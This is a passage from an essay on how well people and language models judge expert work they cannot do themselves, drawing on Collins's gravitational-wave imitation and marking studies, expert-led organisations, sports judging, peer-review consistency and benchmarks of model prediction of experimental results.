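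*Nature* reported this in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax, since he had answered the questions from his own understanding. The headline also makes the result sound more decisive than it was. Seven of the nine judges were undecided, and the two who picked Collins as the physicist would both have done so one time in four by tossing a coin. More notably, none of the nine identified him correctly.

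The rules helped the outsider. The questioner could not ask anything mathematical, or anything personal, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate. An editor removed obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Unlike judges in the standard game, they could not ask their own questions, so nobody could follow up a vague answer. Most of these rules are reasonable for testing whether someone understands a field, since personal memories such as a physicist's of his supervisor are not part of understanding physics.

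The ban on mathematics is a more serious problem. Collins and Evans defended it by saying that physicists don't calculate in meetings or when refereeing papers. The physicist who reviewed their book for Physics World, in *Spot the physicist*, found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist's knowledge of basic physics and experience with instruments and data should count for more than a qualitative grasp of what specialists care about.

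### Answering and marking in 2015

Nine years later Collins repeated the test, partly to see how much he had forgotten. He had attended nearly all the meetings for a decade, but had since been going to about one a year. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions. One was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies, and another was what physicists should conclude if the detectors ran for five years and found nothing.

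This time nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the field. Different groups of markers read all 72 answers in random order. They gave each answer 4 points if its author seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the author seemed to understand it, 2 if the answer was unconvincing, and 1 if the author seemed not to know the subject. The highest possible total for each person was 32.

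| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two informed social scientists | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Gap between the two groups of physicists | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

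Specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the three other physicists, who did little better than the social scientists. The best of the three later told Collins that he had drawn on seminars, popular articles, and papers he had read as a member of peer review and policy committees. People in his position review work in this field, yet the three averaged 2.4 points per answer, not far above "unconvincing".

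For oversight, the columns matter more than the rows, because an overseer's job is closer to marking another person's answer than to writing one. The specialists saw a gap of 8 points between the gravitational-wave physicists and the other physicists, or one full grade per answer. Collins himself saw a gap of 10 points, and the informed social scientists saw half the specialists' gap. The other social scientists saw a gap of only 2 points and gave everyone about the same mark. Collins concludes from this that the public is very easy to fool.

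Collins later asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern to mark the answers too, which comes close to testing the Physics World reviewer's claim. One specialised in theoretical optics and the other in particle physics, but Collins doesn't say which set of marks belonged to whom. One set showed a gap of 7 points, almost as large as the specialists', and the other showed a gap of 1. General training in physics was evidently enough for one of them but of almost no use to the other. The comparison is not quite fair to the reviewer, who was thinking of technical papers with mathematics and data, where a physicist's training would help more than with short prose answers.

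The marker who saw the gap of 7 also gave Collins only 19, against 25 for the gravitational-wave physicists. No other marker separated them so clearly. Collins finds this puzzling and wonders whether style played a part. The marker may also have noticed weaknesses in the physics that the specialists were willing to overlook.

The large difference between the two physicists suggests that results throughout the table may depend on who took part. Each column of social scientists represents only two people, and another pair might have reversed the order of the 4 and the 2. The broad pattern, in which people who know the field see larger differences, is plausible and agrees with the street-crossing results, but there are too few participants to give the exact numbers much weight.

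### An answer that had been right ten years earlier

Collins's gap of 10 does not make him a better marker than the specialists, because a gap measures how well a marker separates two groups on average. A marker can do that and still misjudge particular answers, as Collins did. He gave the gravitational-wave physicists 23 points, while their colleagues gave them 27. When he looked into the difference, he found that some of it came from his own mistakes.

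The clearest case was a question about which kinds of noise the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, would reduce by sitting deep underground and using very cold components. Collins thought the main reason for building underground was to avoid gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors as nearby matter moves. He thought this matter was mostly air. Wind changes the density of the air, and a detector at a shallow depth would escape most of the effect.

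That had been the accepted view when Collins knew the field best. Physicists had since found that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground. Escaping the ripples would require going much deeper, and few people planned to, because there were other ways to compensate. Collins did not know this, so when he read the physicists' answers, he decided that they were all wrong and he was right. He learned otherwise only after many inquiries.

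Collins treats this as a typical result of losing touch with a community. But the change had also appeared in print. He quotes a 2000 review article that gives tides and weather as the cause, and one from 2011 that gives seismic surface waves. Someone who had kept up with the literature could have avoided the mistake without meeting a physicist. The training data of a language model built after 2011 might well include both articles, and the model would then have to work out that the second view had replaced the first.

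He also marked himself more generously than the specialists did, giving himself 28 points where they gave him 25. He had written the answers four months earlier and recognised only two of them. But he still held the beliefs he had when he wrote them, so answers containing his errors looked correct to him. Anyone who marks work based on beliefs they share has the same problem, whether or not they recognise the work.

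Collins was most troubled by losing much of his domain discrimination, the ability to judge which specialists to take seriously. In September 2015, when the first gravitational-wave signal appeared, he saved 104 emails from two days of the physicists' discussion. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. When he told one physicist that an argument in the discussion seemed weird, the physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the person and could not have worked that out. He says that a few emails or a phone call can repair a gap in technical knowledge, but learning whom to take seriously takes years. None of the eight questions tested this ability, so he could still score 25 out of 32.

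Using specialists as the standard has a further problem. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that the game rewards people for sounding like the experts, when much of an outsider's value lies in bringing a different perspective. Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a condition of having interactional expertise. The objection still matters for anyone using the game to choose an overseer, because the specialists would have marked Collins down even if he had been right about gravity gradients and the whole field wrong.

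### Language models as the pretender

A language model can take the pretender's place. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, and took four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Judges then had to find Dennett's answer among the five.

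Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out Dennett's own answer from among GPT-3's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current model's answers would probably be much harder to tell from Dennett's.

About 300 readers of philosophy blogs did roughly as well as the experts. In Collins's marking test, by contrast, people who knew the field noticed far more than people who did not. Perhaps the model's weaker answers were bad philosophy, so judges could spot them without knowing Dennett's views in detail. The study also had no human pretender. If a Dennett scholar had written some of the false answers, the results would show whether the model imitated Dennett better than a person who had spent years on the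 same books.

Studies of therapy have given similar results. Kuhail and colleagues, in *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy* (2024), asked 63 therapists whether transcripts came from sessions with a chatbot or a human therapist. The therapists were right about 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Hatch and colleagues, in *When ELIZA Meets Therapists* (2025), gave 830 people short written responses to couples' problems, some by therapists and some by ChatGPT. The participants could hardly tell which were which and tended to rate ChatGPT's more highly. But most of them were not therapists, and Collins's table suggests that outsiders will find most answers about equally good. The therapists' failure in the first study is better evidence, although a transcript can read like therapy even if the session didn't help anyone.

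Presentation can also decide the result. In a three-way Turing test published in 2025, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. The older GPT-4o, without such a persona, was picked 21% of the time. The models differed as well as the instructions, so the persona may not explain the whole difference. Still, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real people, so they must have been responding to something other than whether a player was human. Collins's editor removed signs of style for this reason, and a game that tests a model's expertise should do the same to both players' answers.

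### Why a pass does not show good judgment

Even with the style removed, the game tests whether a player can produce answers. The player chooses what to include and can keep to what he knows, whereas a reviewer has to assess whatever the author has written, including the part the reviewer understands least. Collins thinks that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one, but his own results suggest that a person can do one without the other. He wrote answers that specialists rated almost as highly as their colleagues', then marked correct answers to the same questions as wrong.

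A good average can also hide a bad mistake. On Collins's scale, a player who gave seven perfect answers and one completely ignorant one would score 29 out of 32, more than the gravitational-wave physicists averaged. This player would easily pass the game, but he would be a poor choice to approve a detector's design if his ignorant answer concerned the one component that could ruin the detector.

A model can become fluent without spending years among specialists, so its judgment needs a separate test. Collins's marking exercise would be a better basis for that test than the standard game. A model could mark the 72 answers without being told who wrote them, and researchers could compare the gap in its marks with the 8-point gap in the specialists' marks. They could then check each of its verdicts, and add some answers that were correct ten years ago but are wrong now. The questions would have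 to be new, because Collins has published the original ones along with an explanation of the one he got wrong.

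## Studies of people who oversee work they cannot do

Imitation games test what people can say about a field, but managers, referees and coaches have to act on their judgments. Some of those judgments can be checked against results, such as games won, which lets researchers compare overseers who once did the work with those who never did.

### Managers, referees and coaches

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, point out that directors of new scientific projects make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed, and that the scientists who do contribute have to respect those decisions. They interviewed two directors of large projects and concluded that directors manage this with interactional expertise and "referred expertise", which is experience carried over from another field.

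In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) later split referred expertise into technical knowledge and knowledge of how scientists behave. A high-energy physicist who takes over a gravitational-wave project may be able to use technical knowledge from his old field, but only once he understands the new one well enough to see where it applies. An experienced manager has also learned that people who champion an approach often insist that rival ideas cannot work and that their own is simple and ready to use. He knows when to discount such claims, even in a field whose physics he barely understands.

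The directors had worked in or managed technical projects before, so their cases don't show that talk alone is enough. The evidence is also thin, since it consists largely of two directors' accounts of their own success. A director whose project had failed might have described his expertise the same way.

Collins makes a similar case for peer reviewers, who he says have rarely practised the exact techniques they are judging. He also sat in on technical committees, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where members at most reported the results of calculations and experiments. Collins and Evans give sports coaches who were never players as another example.

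These examples show that institutions depend on people who judge work they do not do, but not that the judgments are good. Most referees also do research close to the work they review, so they are a poor example of people who can discuss the work but not do it. Collins, Evans and Weinel admit that they still cannot say exactly how to classify referees, because referees rely mainly on interactional expertise yet clearly contribute to the field.

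### Leaders who were good at the work

The economist Amanda Goodall has long argued that organisations of experts do better under leaders who were themselves outstanding at the work. Her best evidence comes from *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011), a study of 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) over seven seasons. Teams won 44.5% of their games under coaches who had never played in the NBA, 48.8% under former players who had never been all-stars, and 53.3% under former all-stars.

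Because better teams might hire more famous coaches, Goodall and colleagues controlled for how much each team spent on players, and in some analyses for lasting differences between teams and for the coach's age, race and coaching experience. Teams coached by a former all-star still won 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points more of their games, or roughly five to nine more games in an 82-game season. Before they changed coaches, teams that hired a former player had been doing no better than teams that hired someone else. Afterward, the teams that hired a former player improved and the others got slightly worse.

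Selection remains a problem, because owners choose coaches and coaches choose teams. Goodall and colleagues tried to correct for this by using only the part of a coach's playing record predicted by facts such as his height and whether he was born in the team's state. The estimated advantage grew, but it became less certain once they also allowed for differences between teams. Selection could also hide part of the advantage. A man who never played in the NBA has to impress an owner in some other way, so those who get the job may be unusually good coaches. Only 16 of the 68 coaches were former all-stars, and a coach who never played in the NBA may have played for years in college. The study therefore mainly compares the very best players with everyone else, rather than people who can play with people who cannot.

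Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, counted how often other scholars had cited the heads of 55 British universities and adjusted the counts for differences between disciplines. She compared these scores with later results in the national research assessment, in which panels of academics rate each department. A score ten points higher was associated with about 2.4 more departments gaining top ratings between 1992 and 2001. Ten points is a large difference, close to the gap between the average scores of heads at the five universities that improved most (13.6) and the five that improved least (3.1).

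The pattern also appeared between 1992 and 1996, but not between 1996 and 2001. Goodall checked whether strong universities were simply attracting distinguished heads, and found no significant link between results in 1992 and the citations of the heads in office in 2001. But a university's ambition could also explain the pattern. A council that wants to improve its research may appoint a well-known scholar and also give him money to hire others, and the departments might have improved just as much under a good administrator with the same budget. Goodall could not test whether a university's results changed when it changed heads.

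Goodall's hospital study has the weakest design of the three. For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), she took the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties and looked up whether the chief executive had trained as a doctor. Hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer care, 51 of the 100 chief executives were doctors, while doctors led only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals nationwide.

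All of this evidence comes from a single year, and Goodall says that the best hospitals may be more likely to look for doctors. The index also includes a survey of what doctors think of each hospital. English data give a further reason for caution. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that the chief executives of English public hospitals affected their hospitals' performance. They report that this was not because the best executives went to struggling hospitals, and in a summary on VoxEU they suggest that political targets or the complexity of hospitals may be responsible. They did not compare doctors with other managers, but if it makes little difference who runs a hospital, it can hardly make much difference whether that person is a doctor.

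Even if all three advantages are real, better judgment may not be the cause. The 26 university heads Goodall interviewed gave four reasons why a scholar might lead a university better. Only one was that scholars understand the work. The others were that academics find scholars more credible, that scholars can demand a standard they have met, and that appointing one shows everybody that research matters. A model that reviews papers would gain nothing from the last of these, and it's not clear that it would gain much from the other two.

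The heads were also judging mostly outside their own fields. A molecular biologist who runs a university has never done research in history or law, and a heart surgeon who runs a hospital may know little about treating cancer. Any help their background gave them in judging was referred expertise. Goodall's results therefore fit Collins and Sanders better than they first seem to. They suggest that having done excellent work in a related field helps, but leave open whether overseers need to have done the work they oversee.

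### Judges who can perform the movement

Studies of sports judging come closer to isolating judgment, because gymnastics judges don't also hire or motivate the people they assess. Alexandra Pizzera (2012), in *Gymnastic Judges Benefit From Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts*, asked 58 judges to rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves rated it more accurately than those who could not. All the judges were qualified, so their training had not made up for being unable to perform the skill. But the judges were not randomly assigned to learn it, and those who had learned it may also have spent more time watching other gymnasts perform it.

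Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, tried to separate the effects of playing basketball from those of watching it. They showed people films of free throws, stopped the films at different points, and asked whether the ball would go in. Professional players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had watched a comparable amount of basketball. The players had an advantage even before the ball left the thrower's hand, so they must have been reading the thrower's body movements.

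Players may still have been better at perceiving movement before they started playing. In *Nonvisual Motor Training Influences Biological Motion Perception*, Antonino Casile and Martin Giese (2006) avoided this problem by teaching blindfolded volunteers an unusual way of swinging their arms, using only spoken and physical guidance. Afterwards the volunteers were better at recognising that movement by sight, although they had never watched themselves do it, and those who had learned it best improved most.

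Together these experiments make a good case that practising a skill helps people judge it when they have to see fine differences in how a body moves. This is somatic knowledge, and the finding supports Dreyfus's remark about the surgeon who cannot tell one cut from another. It has little bearing on judging a grant application. The coaches and journalists might well have been better than the players at explaining why a team kept losing, but Aglioti and colleagues did not test this.

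### Choosing between two experts

Overseers often have to decide which of two specialists to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice could do this with good reason. The novice cannot simply check who is right, because that would take the knowledge he lacks. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use instead:

1. the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
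2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including their formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices find it hard to use arguments directly, since arguments rest on claims only a specialist can check. They can notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other avoids them, which Goldman counts as indirect evidence. This evidence is risky because some people are just better at debating. Interactional expertise helps a good deal. It allowed Collins to find the gap in Barish's case for the big detectors, but he could not settle how serious the gap was.

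Counting experts requires knowing whether they made up their minds separately. Suppose that expert X believes a claim, and that a second expert, Y, agrees. Goldman's test for whether Y adds anything is the ratio

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

If Y repeats whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y judges the matter separately and is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and a novice who was already 80% confident because of X should become about 94% confident. If a thousand people only repeated X's view, the novice should stay at 80%. Y's agreement is evidence even if Y is not completely independent, as long as Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

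To apply the test, an overseer needs social knowledge of the field, specifically who follows whom, but does not need to be able to do the work. Collins, Evans and Weinel cite Weinel's study of Mbeki and AZT, which concluded that the public dispute over the drug was not a real scientific controversy by then. They say that a social scientist familiar with HIV research in the late 1990s could have told Mbeki that he was misrepresenting the consensus.

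The same case shows how credentials can mislead. Kary Mullis, one of the scientists who encouraged Mbeki's doubts, had won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA. Collins and Evans class him among people whose expertise had gone out of date. A novice who judged by prizes would have trusted him over less famous specialists who were still working on AIDS.

An expert's interests are the easiest evidence for an outsider to use. Journalists who learned that tobacco companies were paying certain scientists could discount those scientists' claims without understanding the biology of cancer. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in England likewise doubted official reassurances because its operators had not been fully open in the past. Judging experts by their interests works well when only one side has something to gain, but both sides in a scientific dispute usually have careers at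 stake.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but he can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. After enough correct predictions, he has good reason to trust her about things he can't check. Much expert work offers no such check when a novice needs it. Barish and Collins argued in 2000, and the first gravitational-wave signal appeared in 2015, too late to help anyone choosing between Barish and his critics at the time. Track records are much easier to collect for AI systems, because an overseer can give the same system thousands of problems with known answers. Those results are weaker evidence of how it will do on kinds of problems nobody has yet solved, where an overseer would most need to know whom to trust.

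### When experts' own judgment deserves trust

All these comparisons take specialists' judgment as the standard, and sometimes it is a poor one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks do not, because the market is too irregular to learn from in this way. Kahneman and Klein warn that a person's confidence doesn't show whether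 their intuition is reliable, since people feel just as sure when the conditions are missing.

Chekhov's skill with sapphire crystals fits the conditions well, because he would change something and see within hours or days whether the vibration died away faster. Domain discrimination fits them less well. Collins, Evans and Weinel list what gravitational-wave physicists consider when deciding whether to believe a colleague's result, including the size of his laboratory, the prestige of his university and his nationality. Some of these cues may be useful. But once physicists have decided to ignore someone, they rarely repeat his experiments, so they would seldom learn that a cue had misled them.

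Peer reviewers get even less feedback. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a paper may never hear of it again, and one who recommends a flawed paper may wait years for someone to find the flaw. On Kahneman and Klein's account, there is no reason to expect reviewers to improve much with practice, however good they are at research.

The two NeurIPS experiments measured how consistent reviewers are. In each, two committees reviewed the same submissions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to both committees. Each committee accepted about 26% of them, and the two disagreed on 43 papers, also about 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 39%.

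The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 submissions to find out whether the conference's growth had made its decisions more arbitrary. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report that it had not in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* This time the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Cohen's kappa is about 0.33 for the first experiment and 0.34 for the second, which is better than chance but far from full agreement.

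Most of these reviewers were machine-learning researchers who could do the work themselves, yet they could not agree on which half of the good papers to accept. Contributory expertise evidently does not guarantee consistent verdicts, at least on overall questions such as whether a paper should be accepted. The experiments did not measure how often two reviewers would agree that a particular proof contains a mistake, though they would probably agree more often about that.

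Cortes and Lawrence re-examined the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from individual taste. Scores had no correlation with later citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations measure attention as much as quality, but Cortes and Lawrence reasonably conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising the best ones. A model grader that learned to reproduce such scores would presumably have the same weakness.

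## Tests of what models have learned of unwritten expert knowledge

Scientists predict how experiments will turn out whenever they choose what to try next, often without being able to explain their hunches. A model that can also predict the results has probably learned something that experts seldom write down. Reviewers rarely learn whether they judged a paper correctly, but a prediction can be checked once somebody runs the experiment, and the result does not depend on anyone's taste.

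### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on 200 abstracts from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". Test-takers pick the real version, so guessing gives 50%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test were right 63.4% of the time, and the models averaged 81.4%. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the item raised the human score only to 66.2%.

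The models did not have to explain their choices. Luo and colleagues gave a model each version separately and calculated its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ))

Here t is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each one, xᵢ, based on everything before it. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words in the text. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

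The real abstracts were already public, so a model might have memorised them. To check, Luo and colleagues looked for text that ordinary compression software cannot shrink much but that a model predicts very well. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign of memorisation, but the abstracts did not. The models also did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, though the early articles were more likely to have circulated as preprints before training ended. When given only the sentences that contained the result, the models did much worse, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

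In a follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers with the letters reversed. The smallest model matched the human experts on BrainBench and the largest beat them. Models this small, trained only on papers, could hardly discuss an experiment with a neuroscientist, whether the text ran forward or backward. BrainBench therefore measures something narrower than interactional expertise, namely a sense of which results tend to follow from which methods. Experienced researchers have this sense too, but the models probably did not get theirs by absorbing the researchers' intuitions, because in the original study how hard an item was for models correlated only weakly with how hard it was for people (0.15).

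GPT-4 has shown a similar ability in social science. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, which is good evidence that the model was not just remembering results. But the task mostly required knowledge of how ordinary people react to things, and ordinary people have written a great deal about that.

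Models do much worse when they have to produce the result themselves. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a description of what would happen. To keep the models from recalling or looking up the results, they used only papers published after March 2025, which they say is later than the models' training data, and turned off web search. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right. Experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%.

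The experts knew much better than the models which of their own answers to trust. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right. For an overseer, knowing which answers to trust matters more than the average score, because someone who knows which questions he can answer can pass the rest to somebody else.

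On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. The BrainBench researchers measured confidence as the difference in perplexity between the two versions, calculated from the model's probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The tests also differ in other ways, but a model may have some information about its own reliability that does not show in its answers, much as an expert may have a justified hunch and be unable to report it.

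SciPredict also suggests that the models it tested often had the relevant knowledge but could not identify it as relevant. Collins counts a sense of relevance as part of collective tacit knowledge. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts that experts had selected for each question, accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The models had already learned over 70% of these facts, yet most did better with the known facts included than with them left out. When models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell.

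### Judging which research ideas will work

Machine-learning researchers can test ideas cheaply, so models have many known outcomes to learn from. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked models which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even when they could look up earlier papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and its accuracy rose from about 50% to 77%. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the system could retrieve only papers from before that date.

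Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), but 45 pairs are too few to show how large the system's advantage is. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the human score rose to 27 pairs, although choosing those people after seeing their results inflates that score. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already tried out, the system scored 63.6%. This set controls better for leaks because nothing about those projects had appeared online.

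Training the model on outcomes alone improved its accuracy, but training it to write out its reasoning before answering left accuracy at 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning was poor, because it came from a model that could not yet do the task. Still, the model trained on outcomes alone learned to judge ideas without anyone putting into words how to do it. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the weaker idea did not mislead it, and ideas with complicated mathematics misled it less than they misled the researchers.

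More recent models can do some of this without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, then ran the changes and measured the results. Five models predicted each new score from a description of the change and the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none.

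Under a simple statistical model, choosing the predictor's top-ranked idea gives, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea, or about 70% for Opus 5.5. The experiments were new, so their results could not have leaked, but the tasks came from old public competitions that people have discussed at length. Bansal and colleagues did not ask human engineers to make the same predictions, so it is unclear whether an experienced engineer would score lower than 82%.

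Forecasting what a whole field will do next comes closer to domain discrimination, but it is hard to score because later papers can match a broad forecast more easily than a specific one. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a community's papers up to a certain date and compared the models' forecasts with the papers that followed. The small open model Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its advantage came from this.

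### Sensory judgments learned from text

Some expert knowledge depends on the senses, and text conveys a surprising amount of it. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, which places notes an octave apart near each other because they sound alike. But many published texts describe both, so reproducing them is a fairly easy test.

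*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with published ratings by people. The two agreed well on matters such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, less well on how much people experience a thing through each sense, and least on how much they use each part of the body to deal with it. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on vision. The models may have seen some of the published ratings, but that would have helped with movement as much as with emotion, so it cannot explain the failure. The coaches and journalists who had watched basketball had a similar weakness, since they could not read a shooter's movements as well as players could.

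### Rules that expert tutors follow without stating them

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can work out the rules behind experts' decisions from examples, even when the experts cannot explain them. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert, and asked it to write down the steps that experts follow. The human baseline was a three-step guide that other researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

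They then asked people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to new mistakes, giving each person one of these guides or none. The final sample had 456 participants. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts' on the same mistakes.

| Guidance given to novices | Points below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
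| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's rules, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's rules from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Model's rules from conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices who used GPT-4o's unrestricted rules scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices who used the experts' guide. When GPT-4o wrote rules without the conversations, they were no better than the guide, so it had learned something from the conversations that it had not learned from its training data. That data ended in September 2023, about two weeks before the conversations and the guide appeared online.

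However, the model's rules for tutors were mostly about good manners, such as beginning by acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement. The novices' replies became more caring, but they were not significantly more useful than those of novices with the experts' guide. The guide had listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies, which is harder for a beginner to apply than an instruction to start with it. The rules were also not hard to find in print. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies, general teaching tips from two university websites produced about the same overall quality as the model's rules, although the model's rules made the replies more useful.

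The scoring is a further weakness, because the same model wrote the rules and graded the results. Cho and colleagues got similar results with a different model as the grader, and they had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies. The tutors' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more to a child who is getting a sum wrong. Nobody measured whether children learned more. The study is decent evidence that models can put relational tacit knowledge into words, at least when that knowledge shows in what experts write. It provides less evidence about collective tacit knowledge, which affects whom experts listen to.

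### A paper that physicists chose not to read

Collins and Thorne describe a small study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper argued that the usual detectors, which send laser light through a vacuum, could not detect gravitational waves properly. A physics professor at a university had written it, and one of the physicists called it "professionally done", with clear figures and well-explained equations. They all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field into eight reasons:

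1. Their training had taught them what to pay attention to.
2. The style seemed wrong in ways they could not fully state.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The journal and the paper relied on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
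8. It was a typical paper against relativity, and physicists had long ago stopped taking those seriously.

The physicists gave the last seven reasons, and Collins added the first. He and Thorne regard nearly all of them as tacit. Their view is convincing for style, but a model with a search engine could look up the author's record or count how often the journal's authors cite one another. It would then have to decide how much mutual citation is too much. Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper might fail such a test because it cites Collins so often.

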